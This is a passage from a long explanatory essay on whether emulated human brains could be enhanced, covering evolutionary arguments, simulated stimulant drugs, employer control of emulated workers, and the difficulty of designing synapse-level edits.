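In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and Sandberg developed a more careful version of this argument. They say anyone proposing an enhancement should ask why, if the change would be an improvement, evolution has not already made it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and describe three kinds of good answer: the trade-offs have changed since humans evolved, what we value differs from what evolution selects for, or evolution could not reach the change. The lack of an answer doesn't prove the change will fail, but it is a reason to expect a hidden drawback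 and look for it. Good evidence from trials can still outweigh this concern.

Trade-offs can change because modern life differs from the lives of hunter-gatherers. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Suppose an adult uses 2,000 kilocalories a day, 400 of them in the brain, and a mutation improves the brain but raises its energy use by 10 per cent. The extra 40 kilocalories a day are less than half a banana, which is trivial for someone with plenty of food. Over a year, though, they add up to about a week's food, which a forager close to starvation might not have had to spare. Selection could therefore have removed a mutation that would benefit most people now.

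Birth was another limit on brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and the pelvis also has to suit walking upright. The brain could have grown more after birth, but that would have meant a longer childhood, which was much riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is today. Caesarean sections have partly removed the limit on head size.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) applies the same reasoning to stimulants. A forager had to notice a predator at the edge of vision, while an office worker may have to look at a spreadsheet for hours. A drug that reduced wide awareness and increased sustained focus could therefore have been harmful then and useful now. This is a plausible explanation for why evolution did not already provide the effects of amphetamine and methylphenidate, yet their measured benefits in healthy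 people are small. Such an explanation removes one reason to expect a drug to fail, but it is not evidence that the drug works. The evolutionary case for modafinil is weaker because the drug keeps people awake. Sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy, so nobody can be confident that losing it has become harmless.

Another possible answer is that people care about many things besides having descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of a change in mathematical ability that made someone love proofs so much that they lost interest in status and never had children. Selection would work against the change, but the person might be very happy with it. To use this answer, an engineer has to identify the effect that reduces the number of descendants and judge it acceptable. Otherwise the change could have a much worse effect that the engineer has missed. As a warning, Bostrom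 and colleagues mention mice that were genetically engineered to have better memories and turned out to be more sensitive to pain as well.

Evolution also can't reach every useful design. DNA codes for proteins, so no animal could have grown silicon chips to help it think. Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, and the appendix may be an example. Having no appendix would probably have been safer before surgery existed, but a smaller one is more likely to become infected, so selection may have prevented it from gradually disappearing. One gene often affects several traits. The ε4 version of the apolipoprotein E gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the risk of childhood diarrhoea, and a mutation that removes the harm may also remove the benefit.

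### How fast a useful mutation spreads

Selection is also slow. Suppose each copy of a mutation raises a person's expected number of descendants by a fraction s. In a large, well-mixed population, the time it takes to go from 0.01 per cent of gene copies to 50 per cent is roughly

generations = 9.2 ÷ s

where 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 9,999, the initial odds against a gene copy having the mutation. An advantage of 10 per cent (s = 0.1) takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years at 25 years per generation. An advantage of 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, which is most of the time that our species has existed.

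Bostrom and Sandberg, who give these figures, describe the mutation as recessive, meaning that a person needs two copies to benefit, but the figures fit a mutation that helps anyone with even one copy. A recessive mutation would take about a thousand times as long to spread, because almost nobody has two copies of a rare mutation. Even when one copy is enough to help, most new mutations with a 0.1 per cent advantage disappear by chance before they become common enough for selection to spread them reliably.

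So the argument is strong only against large, simple improvements. A mutation with a big advantage would have had ample time to spread, but thousands of slightly useful ones may still be rare or may never have occurred.

### Does human variation refute the argument?

*The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (JanBrauner, 2019) offers iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples, since both are simple and seem to work.

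The benefit of iodine supplements is consistent with the argument. Iodine is a chemical element, so no mutation could have enabled the body to make it. Supplements help people whose diet lacks iodine and do little for those who already get enough. An emulation has no diet, so it could not be improved in a similar way, although iodine deficiency in childhood may have left lasting effects on the scanned brain.

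Coffee is a better counterexample. Mutations could have produced much the same effect as caffeine even though the human body never evolved a way to make it. Caffeine blocks receptors for adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy, and a mutation could have made those receptors less sensitive. A trade-off with sleep more likely explains why humans didn't evolve this effect, since a permanent mutation would also keep them alert at midnight. People can now manage that trade-off by choosing when to drink coffee.

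A harder fact to explain is that people differ so much in intelligence, and that some of the difference is genetic. If selection had already pushed intelligence to its best level, these differences should have mostly disappeared. One explanation is that harmful mutations keep arising while selection slowly removes them. For a mutation that does some harm even in a single copy, the balance settles at about

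share of gene copies affected = rate of new mutations ÷ harm per copy

Suppose one in 100,000 copies of a gene breaks each generation, and each broken copy reduces a person's expected number of descendants by 0.1 per cent. Then about 1 per cent of copies will be broken at any time. If 5,000 genes behaved like this, the average person, who has two copies of each, would carry about 100 broken ones. These numbers are only illustrative, but selection could in this way favour a trait for a very long time and still leave the typical person well short of the best brain that human genes could build.

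Geneticists haven't established how much of the variation in intelligence comes from harmful mutations. Some of it could exist because higher intelligence has drawbacks, or because it helps more in some environments than in others. Whatever the cause, the differences involve thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so they don't refute Algernon's Law, which is about simple changes. But they show that living brains can work much better than average without obvious serious harm. Bostrom and Sandberg note that people with higher IQs tend to earn more and cope better with everyday tasks, though in many modern societies they have fewer children.

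This evidence is of limited use for enhancing an emulation. Genes affect intelligence largely by influencing how a brain grows, and an emulation copies an adult brain after most of that growth has finished. Correcting the broken genes in the emulation would not rewire it. An engineer would need to work out how the brain would have grown with the corrected genes.

Recent evolution might show that selection was still improving the brain. Bostrom and Sandberg cite research from 2005 suggesting that new versions of two brain-development genes began spreading, one within the past 37,000 years and the other within the past 5,800. Later research found that people who carried these versions did not have higher IQs, and other geneticists disputed the evidence that selection had spread them.

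Geneticists have since studied many variants together by comparing DNA from ancient skeletons and living people, mainly from Europe and western Asia. They reported that variants associated today with longer schooling and higher test scores had become more common over roughly the past 10,000 years. Researchers dispute what this means. The associations come from modern people and partly reflect their families and ancestry, so they may not predict much about Bronze Age farmers, who never went to school. Selection could also have favoured the same variants for some other effect. If the result is right, human intelligence was not at a fixed optimum 10,000 years ago. But it would be evidence of many tiny changes over hundreds of generations, which an engineer couldn't easily copy in a finished brain.

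### Trade-offs between mental abilities

Food and childbirth are limits on the body. Other trade-offs come from the work a mind has to do, and would probably affect software too.

One of these is when to give up. Suppose a researcher spends t hours on a lead. By then she has found a fraction 1 − e^(−t/2) of whatever it has to offer, and it takes her an hour to find another lead. Her rate of discovery is

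(1 − e^(−t/2)) ÷ (t + 1)

The rate is highest, at 0.21 leads' worth per hour, if she moves on after about 1.7 hours. An enhancement that doubled her persistence would raise her rate from 0.15 to 0.20 if she used to give up after half an hour, but lower it from 0.17 to 0.11 if she used to continue for four hours. This is a simple model, but it could explain why the volunteers who worked longer on the knapsack problems did no better. Running her mind on a faster computer would shorten both the work and the search, so she would make more discoveries per day, but the best balance between work and search would stay the same.

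Different abilities may also compete for the same neurons. Suppose each ability's score is the square root of the number of neurons devoted to it, in millions, and two abilities have 50 million each. Both score 7.1. Moving 20 million neurons from one to the other raises the first score to 8.4 but lowers the second to 5.5, so the total falls. An even split gives the highest total, and the total falls faster as the split becomes more uneven. Enlarging the brain could avoid this tradeoff, because adding 20 million new neurons to one ability would bring the same gain without taking any from the other.

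Too much of one ability can also interfere with another. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man, Solomon Shereshevsky, who seemed able to remember almost anything but had trouble recognising faces, because he noticed every change of expression. Recognising a face depends on ignoring most of what changes in it. One unusual case proves little about other people, but any system that learns would face the same problem, because storing every detail is different from working out which details matter.

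There is also strong evidence that such trade-offs aren't the main cause of differences between people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, whereas if abilities mainly competed, high scores on one would usually go with low scores on another. Abilities could still compete within each brain. Rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars than poor people, even though nobody can spend the same pound on both. Similarly, some people may have more of whatever resource their abilities share, such as healthy neurons. An enhancement that increased this resource would be much more useful than one that only reallocated it.

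### What changes in an emulation

Software would remove many of the limits that shaped the brain. Bostrom and Sandberg wrote about living people, and the table extends their argument to emulations.

| Limit on the evolution of brains | In an emulation |
|---|---|
| Calories | Gone, though computing and electricity cost money |
| Birth canal and skull size | Gone |
| Infection, and the energy needed to fight it | Gone |
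| Dangers of a long childhood | Mostly gone, if someone protects and teaches the emulation |
| Dependence on chance mutations and many generations | Gone, because an editor can make many changes at once |
| Competition for the same neurons | Remains unless engineers add more |
| Persisting with a task or switching | Remains |
| Remembering details or learning general patterns | Remains |
| Dependence of each part on how the others work | Remains |

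An emulation copies a brain that evolved under limits, so removing one doesn't improve the brain by itself. Someone still has to find the features that save energy or space and work out what should replace them. For instance, most neurons fire rarely, partly because firing uses a lot of energy. Evolution might have missed an improvement here because calories were limited, and an emulation could allow more firing. But sparse firing may also help keep memories distinct, and too much excitation can cause seizures, so more firing isn't necessarily the improvement.

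The argument applies most strongly to parameter changes. Mutations can readily alter how much of a receptor or enzyme the body makes, and many such changes require few extra calories, so most of them have probably arisen and undergone selection many times. For one of these changes to be an improvement now, the trade-off would have to have changed for some reason other than calories, as it may have for attention. Enlarging the brain looks more promising because limited food and the size of the birth canal clearly favored smaller brains, and neither constraint applies to software.

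Local edits are a different case because mutations can't make most of them. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or some 6 billion bits of information, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Genes therefore can't specify each synapse separately, and selection has never been able to test most changes to individual ones. Learning can test them, however, because it adjusts synapses throughout a person's life, so anyone proposing a local edit should also ask why learning didn't already make it. Sometimes there will be a good answer, because a person learns only from their own experience and a synapse changes mainly in response to nearby activity. An editor could use information the person never had, or compare the entire brain before and after a change.

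## Reproducing a stimulant inside a simulated brain

The simplest way to enhance an emulation might be to copy a drug that people already take. Reproducing amphetamine would mean changing the simulation's parameters, which wouldn't require understanding how the brain's circuits produce thought. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects changes of roughly this kind. He describes a future economy in which emulated minds, or "ems", do most of the work, and assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to reorganise an em usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks". One possible tweak would suppress sexual desire, perhaps with an on-off switch, to leave more time for work.

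The psychiatrist Scott Alexander took the idea further. In his review of the book, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he argues that simulated Adderall would be stronger than the pill and have almost none of its drawbacks. (He meant this as a warning, because he expected employers to keep all their workers on it.) He gives four reasons:

1. An emulation has no body for the drug to harm.
2. Software could apply the drug only to the parts of the brain where it helps.
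3. An operator could stop the drug's action at any moment.
4. If the drug damaged a mind badly, the operator could go back to a saved state.

These reasons are fairly convincing for a copy that runs for one day. They are much weaker for a mind that continues for years, because addiction, tolerance and psychosis all develop in the brain. They also give little reason to expect larger benefits, since a stimulant mostly moves a brain towards the best state it can already reach.

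### How researchers simulate drugs today

Neuroscientists already simulate drugs, though in models far simpler than an emulation. Around 2000, Daniel Durstewitz and colleagues, and separately Nicolas Brunel and Xiao-Jing Wang, simulated dopamine in small networks of prefrontal neurons that performed one task. Neurons that excite one another can keep firing after a signal ends, which is a common explanation of how the brain holds something in mind. Dopamine alters the strength of these connections and of the inhibition around them. With suitable changes, the simulated networks held a memory better when distracting signals arrived.

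Avery, Dutt and Krichmar (2013), in *A large-scale neural network model of the influence of neuromodulatory levels*, built a bigger model to test the usual explanation of the inverted U. Too much dopamine or noradrenaline blocks most of the input to the prefrontal cortex, while too little leaves its activity weak and noisy.

*The Effects of Guanfacine and Phenylephrine on a Spiking Neuron Model* (Duggins, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) compared a simulated drug with experiments on monkeys. Guanfacine is a non-stimulant ADHD medicine. It activates the α2A noradrenaline receptor, which closes channels that would otherwise let some of a neuron's input leak away. In the experiments, a monkey saw a cue on the left or right for one second, waited two to eight seconds, and then pressed the button on the side where the cue had been. Monkeys remembered the side better on guanfacine and worse on another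 drug, phenylephrine.

The model stored the side in the activity of 1,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The team added noise and a slow rise in activity to make the model forget, and adjusted it until it forgot about as quickly as an undrugged monkey. They then imitated each drug in three ways, always changing every neuron in the memory network equally.

| What they changed | Guanfacine | Phenylephrine |
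|---|---|---|
| Strength of the connections that sustain the memory | × 1.03 | × 0.985 |
| Constant current into each neuron (model's own units) | + 0.5 | − 0.2 |
| Response to input, and background input | × 1.05 and × 0.95 | × 0.99 and × 1.02 |

All three methods shifted the model's memory in the same direction as the monkeys'. Changes of a few per cent were enough because activity circulates through the network repeatedly, compounding the difference with each pass. The simulated guanfacine also raised firing mainly in neurons that preferred the remembered side, as the real drug does in monkeys, even though the team had changed all the neurons alike. A drug can therefore affect some neurons more than others even if it acts on all of them in the same way.

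Duggins and colleagues take the agreement between the three methods as strong evidence that they have found the basis of working memory, but the methods may agree because many different changes produce the same forgetting curve. One reason to suspect this is that their model matched monkeys given phenylephrine even though it probably simulated the wrong action of the drug. They describe phenylephrine as blocking α2A receptors, but the monkey study used it to activate a different noradrenaline receptor, α1, and pharmacologists also classify it as a drug that activates α1. The comparison was also weak, since the data for each drug condition came from a single monkey.

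Other models cover the whole cortex but don't perform a task. They divide it into regions and represent each by the average activity of its excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Brain scans show how the regions are connected and how much of a given receptor each one contains. The amount of receptor determines how much the drug changes a region's response to input. According to *From neurotransmitters to networks*, Gustavo Deco and colleagues built a model of this kind for LSD in 2018. A map of the serotonin 2A receptor, LSD's main target, gave the best match to scans of people on the drug, but a map of the serotonin 1A receptor did nearly as well.

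Later models extend the method to other drugs and to individual people. *Transient destabilization of whole brain dynamics induced by N,N-Dimethyltryptamine (DMT)* (2025) applies it to a short-acting psychedelic, and *A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* (2026) applies it to anaesthetics and psilocybin. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* reports that models fitted to individuals captured some of the differences in how their brains responded to LSD.

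The whole-cortex model most relevant to stimulants is of atomoxetine, an ADHD drug that raises noradrenaline and dopamine. Monge-Asensio, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-receptor whole-brain modeling reveals affinity-driven chemoarchitectural mechanism of virtual atomoxetine action*, used scans of 24 healthy people resting on the drug and on placebo. In their model, the strength of a region's response to input is

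response = 1 + b + w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₁₅R₁₅

The first fourteen Rs measure how active the genes for dopamine and noradrenaline receptors are in that region, and the last is a ratio of excitatory to inhibitory receptors. The constant b and the weights w are the same for every region. The team chose them to make the model match the scans, so it did not predict the drug's effects from its chemistry alone. The team later found that it could turn the placebo model into a drug model using a single number to shift each receptor's weight according to how tightly the receptor binds its natural chemical. But the resulting changes in connectivity had a correlation of only 0.15 with the real ones.

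Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, warn that a model's match with whole-brain signals does not identify a unique molecular cause. They also explain that researchers simplify their models so much because simulating ten seconds of activity in one human hemisphere, with millions of separate neurons, takes about 200 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). At that rate, simulating a drug's four-hour effect would take 288,000 core-hours, or about 16 days on the 768-core machine they mention.

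None of this shows that a simulated stimulant would make an emulated person think better. The guanfacine network does one very simple task, and the atomoxetine model doesn't do any task. Their connections are also fixed, so they can't reproduce addiction or tolerance, and researchers can't use them to check whether simulated Adderall would be safe.

### Why perfect delivery doesn't raise the peak

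Alexander expected simulated drugs to be much stronger than real ones, but a stronger stimulant isn't necessarily a better one. The earlier equation for the inverted U becomes simpler if x is the strength of dopamine's effect in a person's brain, and 1 is both the best level of x and the best possible score:

performance = 1 − (x − 1)²

Someone at x = 0.7 scores 0.91. A dose that adds 0.3 to x raises their score to the maximum of 1, a gain of 0.09. Twice that dose takes them past the peak and back to 0.91. Someone already at x = 1 loses 0.09 from the 0.3 dose.

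Precise delivery could still be valuable. Suppose half of a group start at 0.7 and half at 1. If everyone takes the 0.3 dose, the gains and losses cancel out and the average doesn't change. If an operator gives it only to those who start at 0.7, the average rises by 0.045. Simulated stimulants could therefore beat the averages from drug trials without raising anyone's peak. The size of the improvement depends on whether large gains and losses cancel out in those averages. If most people respond to stimulants in much the same way, choosing the dose individually would add little.

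To raise performance above the peak, an engineer has to change something other than x. In the equation, the peak is 1 because the first term is 1. If another change raised that term to 1.2, a person at x = 0.7 would score 1.11 without any drug, which is higher than the original brain could score at any dose. In a real brain, the height of the peak presumably depends on how many neurons it has, how they are connected and how noisy they are.

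When Duggins and colleagues removed the noise and the slow rise in activity from their guanfacine model, the network could hold its memory for minutes to hours instead of tens of seconds. No known drug does anything like this, but software might. The team had added both the noise and the rise to make an otherwise stable network forget, whereas an emulation's noise would come partly from ion channels and synapses. Removing that noise could have drawbacks, since some randomness may help a person try new approaches, and a memory that doesn't fade could interfere with the next one.

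Another possibility is to separate effects that a drug ties together. A pill raises dopamine throughout the brain, although different regions might work best at different levels. Let a and b be the strength of dopamine's effect in two regions, with the first at its best at 1.2 and the second at 0.8:

performance = 1.04 − ½(a − 1.2)² − ½(b − 0.8)²

If a and b are always equal, this is the same curve as before, with a peak of 1. Software that sets them separately could reach 1.04. A person who starts at 0.7 in both regions would gain 0.13, compared with at most 0.09 from the pill. This is probably the best argument for dosing an emulation region by region. But the advantage could be small in practice, because each region can already adjust its own receptors to suit the dopamine it gets, and evolution has had a long time to tune the differences between regions.

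### Harms that don't need a body

An emulation has no heart to strain, so one of the more serious dangers of real stimulants would disappear, but the danger of addiction would remain. When something turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the synapses that led to it, making the person more likely to do the same thing again. Amphetamine raises dopamine whether or not anything good has happened, so the brain learns to want the drug. An emulation that learned from rewards as people do would learn this too. With no pills to look for, it could start to crave whatever usually came before a dose, such as a conversation with the operator or the start of a shift.

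Psychosis is also a disorder of the brain. Psychiatrists link it to excess dopamine activity, and most antipsychotic drugs block one type of dopamine receptor. *Improper activation of D1 and D2 receptors leads to excess noise* describes an attempt to explain symptoms of schizophrenia with a spiking model of the prefrontal cortex and connected regions. In the model, the wrong amount of activity at two types of dopamine receptor made the prefrontal neurons noisier. If this noise contributes to psychosis, simulated neurons can develop at least part of the disorder.

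Tolerance arises partly because neurons respond to persistently high dopamine by reducing the number or sensitivity of their receptors. Whether an emulation developed tolerance would depend on how detailed it was, since a model without receptors couldn't reproduce this change.

Alexander proposes avoiding the mental side effects by keeping the drug out of the regions that cause them. Animal experiments offer some support. *Scientific rationale for the use of α2A-adrenoceptor agonists* reports that guanfacine improved monkeys' thinking when researchers infused it into the prefrontal cortex, so it doesn't have to reach the whole brain to be useful. However, *Noradrenergic alpha-2a Receptor Stimulation Enhances Prediction Error Signaling in Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that guanfacine also makes signals clearer in the cingulate cortex and the striatum, which help with shifting attention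 and learning from outcomes. An operator who treated only the prefrontal cortex might lose some of the benefit.

Adderall poses a more basic difficulty. If stimulants help mainly by making work feel more worthwhile, as Kay and colleagues argue, their useful and addictive effects come from closely related circuits. An operator who spared those circuits to avoid the risk of addiction would therefore lose most of the benefit. Targeting specific circuits may be more promising for drugs like guanfacine than for amphetamine.

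A dose confined to one region would also affect others. Atomoxetine makes patterns of activity across the cortex more stable over time, especially towards the back of the brain. When Monge-Asensio and colleagues reset only the frontal regions of their model of the brain on atomoxetine to placebo settings, the extra stability disappeared across the cortex as a whole and mostly disappeared in the network at the back. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen regions did not do this. The result comes from a model of people at rest, but some spread seems unavoidable in any brain whose regions are so closely connected.

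Choosing the right regions would require knowing which of a stimulant's many effects are useful. Tomasi, Manza and colleagues (2025), in *Methylphenidate reorganizes cortical hierarchy through dopaminergic modulation*, gave 60 mg of methylphenidate to healthy adults in two placebo-controlled studies, one of 38 people and one of 20. In both, the drug made the activity of sensory regions less distinct from that of the regions that combine information. The drug changed the organisation of the whole cortex, and nobody yet knows which parts of that change an emulation would need to copy.

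### What an operator could undo

A real pill wears off over several hours, so a dose that helps in the afternoon can disrupt sleep that night. An operator could end a simulated dose when work stopped. Ending the dose would remove the drug, but not any changes the brain had made in response to it.

Suppose dopamine's effect x is the amount of dopamine multiplied by the brain's sensitivity to it. A person starts with 0.7 units of dopamine and a sensitivity of 1, which gives a score of 0.91 on the first equation. The drug raises their dopamine to 1 unit and their score to 1. Over the next few weeks their sensitivity falls to 0.7, which brings x back to 0.7 and the score back to 0.91. If the operator then stops the drug, x drops to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the score to 0.74. The operator can stop the drug instantly, which could make withdrawal more abrupt than it is with a pill.

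If the emulation represented receptors, the operator could also reset the sensitivity to 1. This would cure the tolerance at once, which no doctor can do for a patient. A craving would be harder to remove because it would consist of changes to synapses, mixed in with those from everything else the person had learned during the same weeks.

Restoring a saved state would remove the craving, but it would also erase the rest of that learning. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so an operator could undo a sudden disaster with the loss of only a few minutes of memories. But addiction and psychosis can develop over weeks or months. If an operator noticed delusions after three months and restored a copy from before they began, the person would lose three months of memories and skills, although anything they had written down would survive.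 The operator would also have to notice the problem in time, and people with delusions often don't realise that anything is wrong.

This drawback would matter much less for temporary copies. Hanson expects most of the work in his imagined economy to be done by spurs, his term for copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire when it finishes. A spur wouldn't exist long enough to develop much tolerance or a lasting addiction, and nobody would need its brain in good condition the next day. Alexander's argument that simulated Adderall would be safe is strongest for spurs. Single-dose trials are also most relevant to them, and these suggest a small average gain.

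Spurs might have less need of the drug, though. As Alexander points out, an operator could save an emulated surgeon after one good night's sleep and start a fresh copy whenever the previous one got tired. Modafinil seems to help tired people more than rested ones, so it would probably do less for a surgeon who was always rested. Copying her would give an employer much of what people now use stimulants for, without changing her brain.

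### Employers who control focus and reward

Alexander worried mainly about who would set the dose. He imagined an em who drafts contracts and starts wondering about philosophy. The em's employer wouldn't need to get rid of him, because it could increase his simulated Adderall. Alexander expected employers to keep everyone on the drug all the time, until workers could no longer let their minds drift.

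Alexander was also worried about wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Hanson thinks slavery would be uncommon among ems, partly because wages would be so low that owning a worker would bring little extra profit. Alexander replies that a worker whose boss controlled their reward centres would be worse off than a slave. With both kinds of control, an employer could create people who never thought about anything except their current task and never wanted to.

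Nick Bostrom discussed a similar possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) quotes at length. If software could adjust mood with the digital equivalent of drugs, emulations' happiness would depend little on their living conditions. Their owners would choose whichever mood was most profitable. Bostrom didn't claim to know which mood that would be. He thought it might be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulations could have very good lives, or an anxious determination to avoid mistakes.

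Employers might not need drugs to get obedient workers. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), argued that they would copy humble workaholics who already liked serving an employer and had little personal life. He also thought they might use pain. Hanson had argued that employers rarely use pain today because it motivates skilled workers poorly. Caplan replied that free workers treated this way would quit, which an emulated worker might be unable to do.

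In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to Alexander that a mind with everything but focus removed would be a worse worker. People get more done when they take breaks, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities that someone absorbed in a task would miss. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to maintain. Hanson added that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also wrote long essays, was the sort of person employers would want to copy largely unchanged.

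Experiments with real stimulants partly support Hanson. The volunteers who took them worked longer on the knapsack problems but less systematically, and the chess players spent so long thinking that they lost more games by running out of time. A drug that prevented people from leaving a task could make both effects worse.

His reply is much less convincing for spurs. Hanson thinks that many of their tasks would take about an hour, short enough to do without a break, and a copy that stops at the end of the day has no career or marriage to look after. An employer could keep one unmodified mind to choose problems and deal with colleagues, and give simulated stimulants to hundreds of short-lived copies that did the routine work. The unmodified mind would keep its wandering thoughts because they were useful, but most of the workers would be copies without them. Hanson also acknowledges that he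 offers no long-term assurances.

He doesn't directly answer the point about reward switches. An employer probably wouldn't leave one on all the time, because a brain that gets the same reward whatever it does can't learn which actions are better. Rewarding a worker for results would make more sense, but the employer could only reward results that someone had measured, and the worker might come to care about the measurement more than the work. The switch would therefore be a poor tool for managing scientists, whose best ideas can take years to recognise, but it could be very effective for routine work that is easy to check.

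## Editing individual neurons and synapses by design

An operator could simulate a stimulant without knowing what any particular neuron does, but editing individual neurons or synapses requires much more knowledge. Someone who wants to improve a mind by strengthening 1,000 synapses has to choose them from at least 100 trillion.

### Running a brain without understanding it

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), long before *The Age of Em*, Hanson gave a reason to expect this knowledge to be missing. He compared emulating a brain to porting software, which means translating a program to run on a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it is written in. In a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small parts such as neurons and synapses, so engineers would only have to understand those parts to emulate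 the brain.

Being able to run a brain doesn't give anyone the ability to redesign it. Suppose a company still uses a payroll program from 1975, and everyone who wrote it has retired. A programmer could translate it line by line, and the new version would pay people correctly. But if the government then changed the tax on overtime, the programmer would have to find the lines that calculate overtime and work out what else depends on them, which the translation didn't require. Hanson expected that if people's understanding of the brain stayed limited, they might add a lot to themselves on the outside but would remain "basically the same sort of people" inside.

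Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, describes two forms an emulated brain's software could take. One is an enormous list of numbered neurons with their properties and connections. In the other, researchers have worked out what the brain's parts do, and the code has readable components with names like "value function" and "prediction error". Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks people could do little with the unreadable version except run it, and that changing bits at random would mostly break it.

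Most random edits to a few synapses would probably have no noticeable effect, since brains keep working after losing some neurons. Larger random edits would do damage, and improvements would be rare among edits of any size.

Byrnes also doubts that anyone could build a working emulation without reverse engineering the brain first. During breastfeeding, neurons that make the hormone oxytocin fire together in a burst every few minutes, which releases milk. Researchers needed about twenty years to explain how the cells synchronise, even though they knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to reproduce. The answer involved the cells releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. In another example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid that food. The taste starts chemical changes in certain neurons that last for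 three to eight hours, so an experiment that followed these neurons for a few seconds would miss the changes.

The disagreement between Byrnes and Hanson matters a lot for how soon enhancement could follow emulation. If Byrnes is right, emulations will arrive later than Hanson expected, but their builders will already understand much of what they might want to edit. On Hanson's view, the first emulations could be almost impossible to understand.

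Even Byrnes expects what a particular person has learned to remain a "giant illegible" collection of numbers, though he thinks researchers could come to understand the brain's learning methods. He guesses that these methods involve at most a few thousand distinct components, because only about 20,000 genes have to specify the whole body, including the brain. An engineer might therefore know how to make someone learn faster long before knowing which synapses to change to make them better at chess.

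### Why one synapse is hard to change safely

The same synapse can take part in many memories. Suppose a neuron should fire only for Anna's face, and that it fires when its active inputs add up to at least 1. It has three inputs, with strengths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, and each face activates two of them.

| Face | Active inputs | Original total | Add 0.2 to input 2 | Add 0.2 to input 1 | Add 0.1 to input 1 |
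|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Beth | 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clara | 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

At first the neuron doesn't recognise Anna. Strengthening input 2 by 0.2 fixes that but makes the neuron mistake Beth for Anna. Strengthening input 1 by 0.2 instead makes it mistake Clara for Anna. Only the smallest edit works for all three people, and an editor who knew about Anna and Beth but not Clara couldn't have known that it was better than strengthening input 1 by 0.2.

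A neuron in the cortex has thousands of inputs, and its output affects thousands of other cells. To improve a memory by design, an editor needs to know which neurons take part, what their activity represents, and which other memories and skills use the same connections. The editor also needs to know what a better result would be, which is easy in this example because each face has a right answer.

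### An experiment on a computer chip

Perhaps complete data would provide this knowledge. Neuroscientists can't check, because they have never had complete data on a brain and don't know what the right explanation would look like. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood. Computers such as the Apple I used it, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console.

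Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced all its wiring and built a simulation that gave the state of every wire and all 3,510 transistors (the switches that do the computing). The simulation was accurate enough to run the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the games as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

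Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Disabling one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Individual transistors help carry out simple operations such as adding two numbers, and a game fails if it needs a transistor that no longer works. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the chip has a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The team also tried methods that sort parts by their connections and look for patterns in their activity. These found some real structure, but nothing close to the explanation that electrical engineering students learn.

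The result is evidence against the idea that recording everything will make a system easy to understand. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, had already predicted that better tools would shift neuroscience's main difficulty from obtaining data to interpreting it. The chip should be far easier to understand than a brain, because it has only one type of transistor, doesn't behave randomly, and doesn't rewire itself. Removing parts one at a time also misses backups, where either of two parts can do the job. Testing every pair of transistors would take about 6.2 million experiments, and a human brain has far too many pairs of neurons to test.

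An emulation would still help researchers understand the brain faster. They could restart it from one saved state, change a single synapse and see where its activity first differed from the previous run. They could repeat this as often as they liked, which is impossible with a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely, so researchers need to disturb neurons and measure what happens. They also list basic insight into perception, memory and decision-making as one reason to build emulations.

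Jonas and Kording's chip experiment had limits that researchers could overcome. They tested only three complicated games, and they acknowledge that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation instead. They also used only methods that were already popular, and people with full access to an emulation would invent better ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that having an emulation won't automatically lead to understanding, but only weak evidence that researchers could never reach it.

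Designed edits would start from limited knowledge of the brain's circuits. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that neuroscientists don't even have a list of all the circuits in the human brain. His colleague Ila Fiete sees promise in early work that infers what individual neurons do from wiring and existing knowledge of a circuit. She says the challenge will be doing this for the rest of the brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do.

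### Mice with better memories

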